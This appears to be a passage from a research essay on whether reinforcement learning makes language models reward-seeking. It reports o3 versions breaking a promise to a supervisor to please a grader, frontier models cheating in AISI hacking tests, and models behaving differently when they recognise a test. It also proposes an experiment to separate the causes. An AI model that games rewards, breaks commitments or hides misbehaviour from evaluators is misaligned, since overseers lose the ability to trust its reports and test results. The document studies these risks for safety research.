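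This resembles Kenton and colleagues' test for an agent, in which a mouse changes direction after learning that the cheese has moved. A model that writes a certain kind of code purely out of habit would write the same code no matter how the documents described graders.

The grader and the users needed opposite preferences. In early trials, the researchers described only one party's wishes, and models tended to assume that everyone else shared them, so a model that adopted the grader's style might have been trying to please its users. The researchers also avoided stating the preferences in the prompt, because a capable model may recognise such a prompt as a test and do what it thinks the testers want.

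The researchers checked the method on three models, each deliberately trained to please either the grader, the user or OpenAI's leadership. It usually identified whom the model had been trained to please, but the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four sets of tasks. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that model, which had leaned towards the grader to begin with.

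The researchers trained 36 copies of each of the four versions of o3, covering every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and European Union law on three matters of coding style. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader, whichever party it was paired with. The results changed much less between versions when the documents described a conflict between two of the other parties. The shift toward the grader was clear on short programming problems, but results were mixed on some longer tasks.

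Coding style is harmless, so the researchers also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, and then found that it needed the tool to finish its job. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing the job while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
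|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version kept its promise more often than the early one when it believed that honesty would be rewarded, so it hadn't simply become less honest. The grader's influence grew during training, and the same pattern appeared in a test that tempted the models to falsify reports. The gap between the two beliefs rises from about 0.7 to 4.2 in log-odds, a scale that Højmark and colleagues use for coding style because it treats rare and common behaviours alike.

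This is among the best available evidence that outcome training can produce strategic behaviour, because it compares stages of one training run. Models from different companies differ in size, data, design and safety training, any of which might explain a difference in behaviour. The versions of o3 began from the same network and learned most of what they knew about the world from the same text. The artificial documents were also the same for every version, so if they made the grader sound more persuasive than the users, they would raise all the results without producing a trend.

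But reinforcement learning also makes a model better at reasoning, so the comparison doesn't hold ability fixed. A later version might learn the documents more thoroughly, or reason for longer and so be more likely to recall them. Højmark and colleagues examined these explanations and concluded that none adequately accounts for the trend. However, they studied only one run, and they didn't compare it with a version of o3 that had received an equal amount of further training by prediction alone.

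They found a similar effect in models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks where cheating earned rewards. In one test of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points after this training. For Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points.

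In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the o3 result on the open model Olmo 3 but did not find the effect. The study compared versions of the model from before and after reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check. Perhaps this kind of training doesn't always make a model aim for what its grader rewards, which would fit the small change in Kimi. Alternatively, the artificial documents may not have worked. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their own method extensively and warn that a negative result on a new model would be hard to interpret.

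Even the late version of o3 was strategic mainly about its score. A system that pursues a high score could try to take control of the scoring, but these results don't show a lasting plan to gain power. Højmark and colleagues deliberately count a model as reward-seeking whether it pursues a good score for its own sake or as a means to something else, so their measurements don't distinguish between the two.

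### Why variety may favour seeking reward

A model can earn rewards by learning what works in each task, or by working out what the grader is looking for. *Physics of RL* proposes that the second approach becomes more likely as training tasks become more varied. In its simplified model, the average reward on a task is

p × S + (1 − p) × L

where p is the probability that the system reasons about the reward, S is its average reward when it does, and L is its average reward when it relies on skills specific to the task. Suppose S is 0.6, L is 0.4, and p is one in a thousand. Reasoning about the reward works better, so training makes it more common. But the task-specific skills improve as well. If L catches up with S while p is still tiny, the advantage disappears and p stops growing.

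Adding more kinds of task can change whether training favors learning what works on each kind or reasoning about what the grader wants. Suppose a developer can run 100,000 attempts. With ten kinds of task, each gets 10,000 attempts, which may be enough to learn what works there, but with a thousand kinds, each gets only 100. Reasoning about what the grader wants applies to every task, so a system that does it gets practice from all 100,000 attempts in either case. In the simplified model, the rarer this reasoning is at the start, the more kinds of task it takes for it to become dominant.

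The conclusion depends on the model's assumptions that reasoning about the reward gives an advantage on average and carries over from one task to another at least as well as task-specific skills do. One reader of the essay pointed out that arithmetic also carries over well, and it has nothing to do with pleasing a grader. Varied training might therefore favour good general reasoning instead. The essay warns against taking the details too seriously before anyone has measured these quantities in real systems.

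Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, takes up that task. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning, and tests it on several models and training methods. Measurements like these would let researchers test arguments about training that have so far been mostly qualitative, such as the one about variety.

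If the hypothesis in *Physics of RL* holds for the largest models, training a single agent to do every kind of office work would also encourage it to think about its grader. Developers would vary its tasks to give it general ability, and that variety would have this effect even if the agent's knowledge stayed the same. Varied questions would not have this effect on a predictor trained under LawZero's rule of consequence invariance, because influencing events would never improve its score.

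### Cheating among the leading models

Tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) don't show each new model cheating more than the one before, which we might expect if knowledge or capability were enough to produce strategic behaviour. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates from 475 runs of each model on hacking exercises with set limits. GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6% and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1%. The differences between successive GPT models could easily be chance. The models probably also differ in knowledge, design and outcome training, so the rates can't show what makes one cheat more than another. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the institute concluded that training techniques, including alignment training,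 strongly influence this behaviour, alongside capability.

Cheating isn't always strategic. AISI counts as cheating any action that breaks the rules or goes outside the task to reach the goal by a shortcut. When AISI asked the models about their attempted cheating, they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood what the rules allowed. Such a model has made an error about its instructions, though it may still be pursuing the goal of the exercise.

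Reinforcement learning can make a model's behaviour better or worse, depending on what it rewards. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four games with loopholes in their scoring, which language models often learned to exploit without being told to. By contrast, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI rewarded models for beneficial traits in realistic situations. The models then did better on dozens of tests of good behaviour, including some in areas the training had not covered.

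A model that behaves better isn't necessarily less strategic. The late version of o3 kept most of its promises when it believed its grader valued honesty. Anyone who saw only those results would have thought it the more trustworthy of the two versions.

A low cheating rate could also mean that a model recognises tests. If a model recognised nine tests out of ten, never cheated in those, and cheated in half of the rest, its overall rate would be 5%. Models sometimes recognise tests. In one example from Højmark and colleagues, GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between its grader's preferences and its users' as a test, and submitted the code that users preferred. A cheating rate from a test may therefore understate the rate in ordinary work.

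### An experiment that would separate the causes

No study has yet varied knowledge alone in the most capable models. The o3 study comes close to varying outcome training alone, but the training also improved the model's reasoning. A better experiment would vary knowledge and outcome training independently.

Researchers could take several base models trained on increasing amounts of text, up to the level of the best current systems, and make three copies of each. They would leave the first copy unchanged, train the second further in prediction on solved problems and recorded results from a set of tasks, and train the third with reinforcement learning on the same tasks. The second copy matters because reinforcement learning also exposes a model to new material, which might have effects of its own.

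The researchers would then test how far each copy's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what its outputs bring about, using the method of Højmark and colleagues or something like it. A separate exam, perhaps in forecasting, would check that copies of the same base model still knew about the same amount. The possible explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Copies trained only to predict, as knowledge increases | Copies with reinforcement learning, as knowledge increases |
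|---|---|---|
| Knowledge produces strategic behaviour | It increases | It increases |
| Outcome training produces it | It stays near zero | It appears at every level |
| Outcome training produces it and knowledge strengthens it | It stays near zero | It increases |

Bengio's account of reinforcement learning fits the last row best. His account of imitation complicates the middle column, because a base model trained on text about graders might write as an AI assistant character that tries to please them, and the behaviour would then belong to that character. The researchers could reduce this problem by also asking for plain forecasts and checking whether the errors were consistently biased towards some outcome.

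Giving every model the same amount of reinforcement learning would be hard. A knowledgeable model may solve most of the tasks from the start, so nearly all its attempts score alike and training has little to select between. It may also discover ways of earning reward that a weaker model would never try. Researchers would have to compare the models both after equal numbers of attempts and at equal scores, and repeat each run several times to see how much the results vary by chance.

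Training a new series of large base models for this purpose would be extremely expensive. A company that had kept the base models behind its last few releases could run a smaller version of the experiment by training each one with the same short run of reinforcement learning. Researchers outside the companies would have to use open models such as Olmo 3. They could learn a good deal about training, but not what happens when a system knows as much as the best models do.
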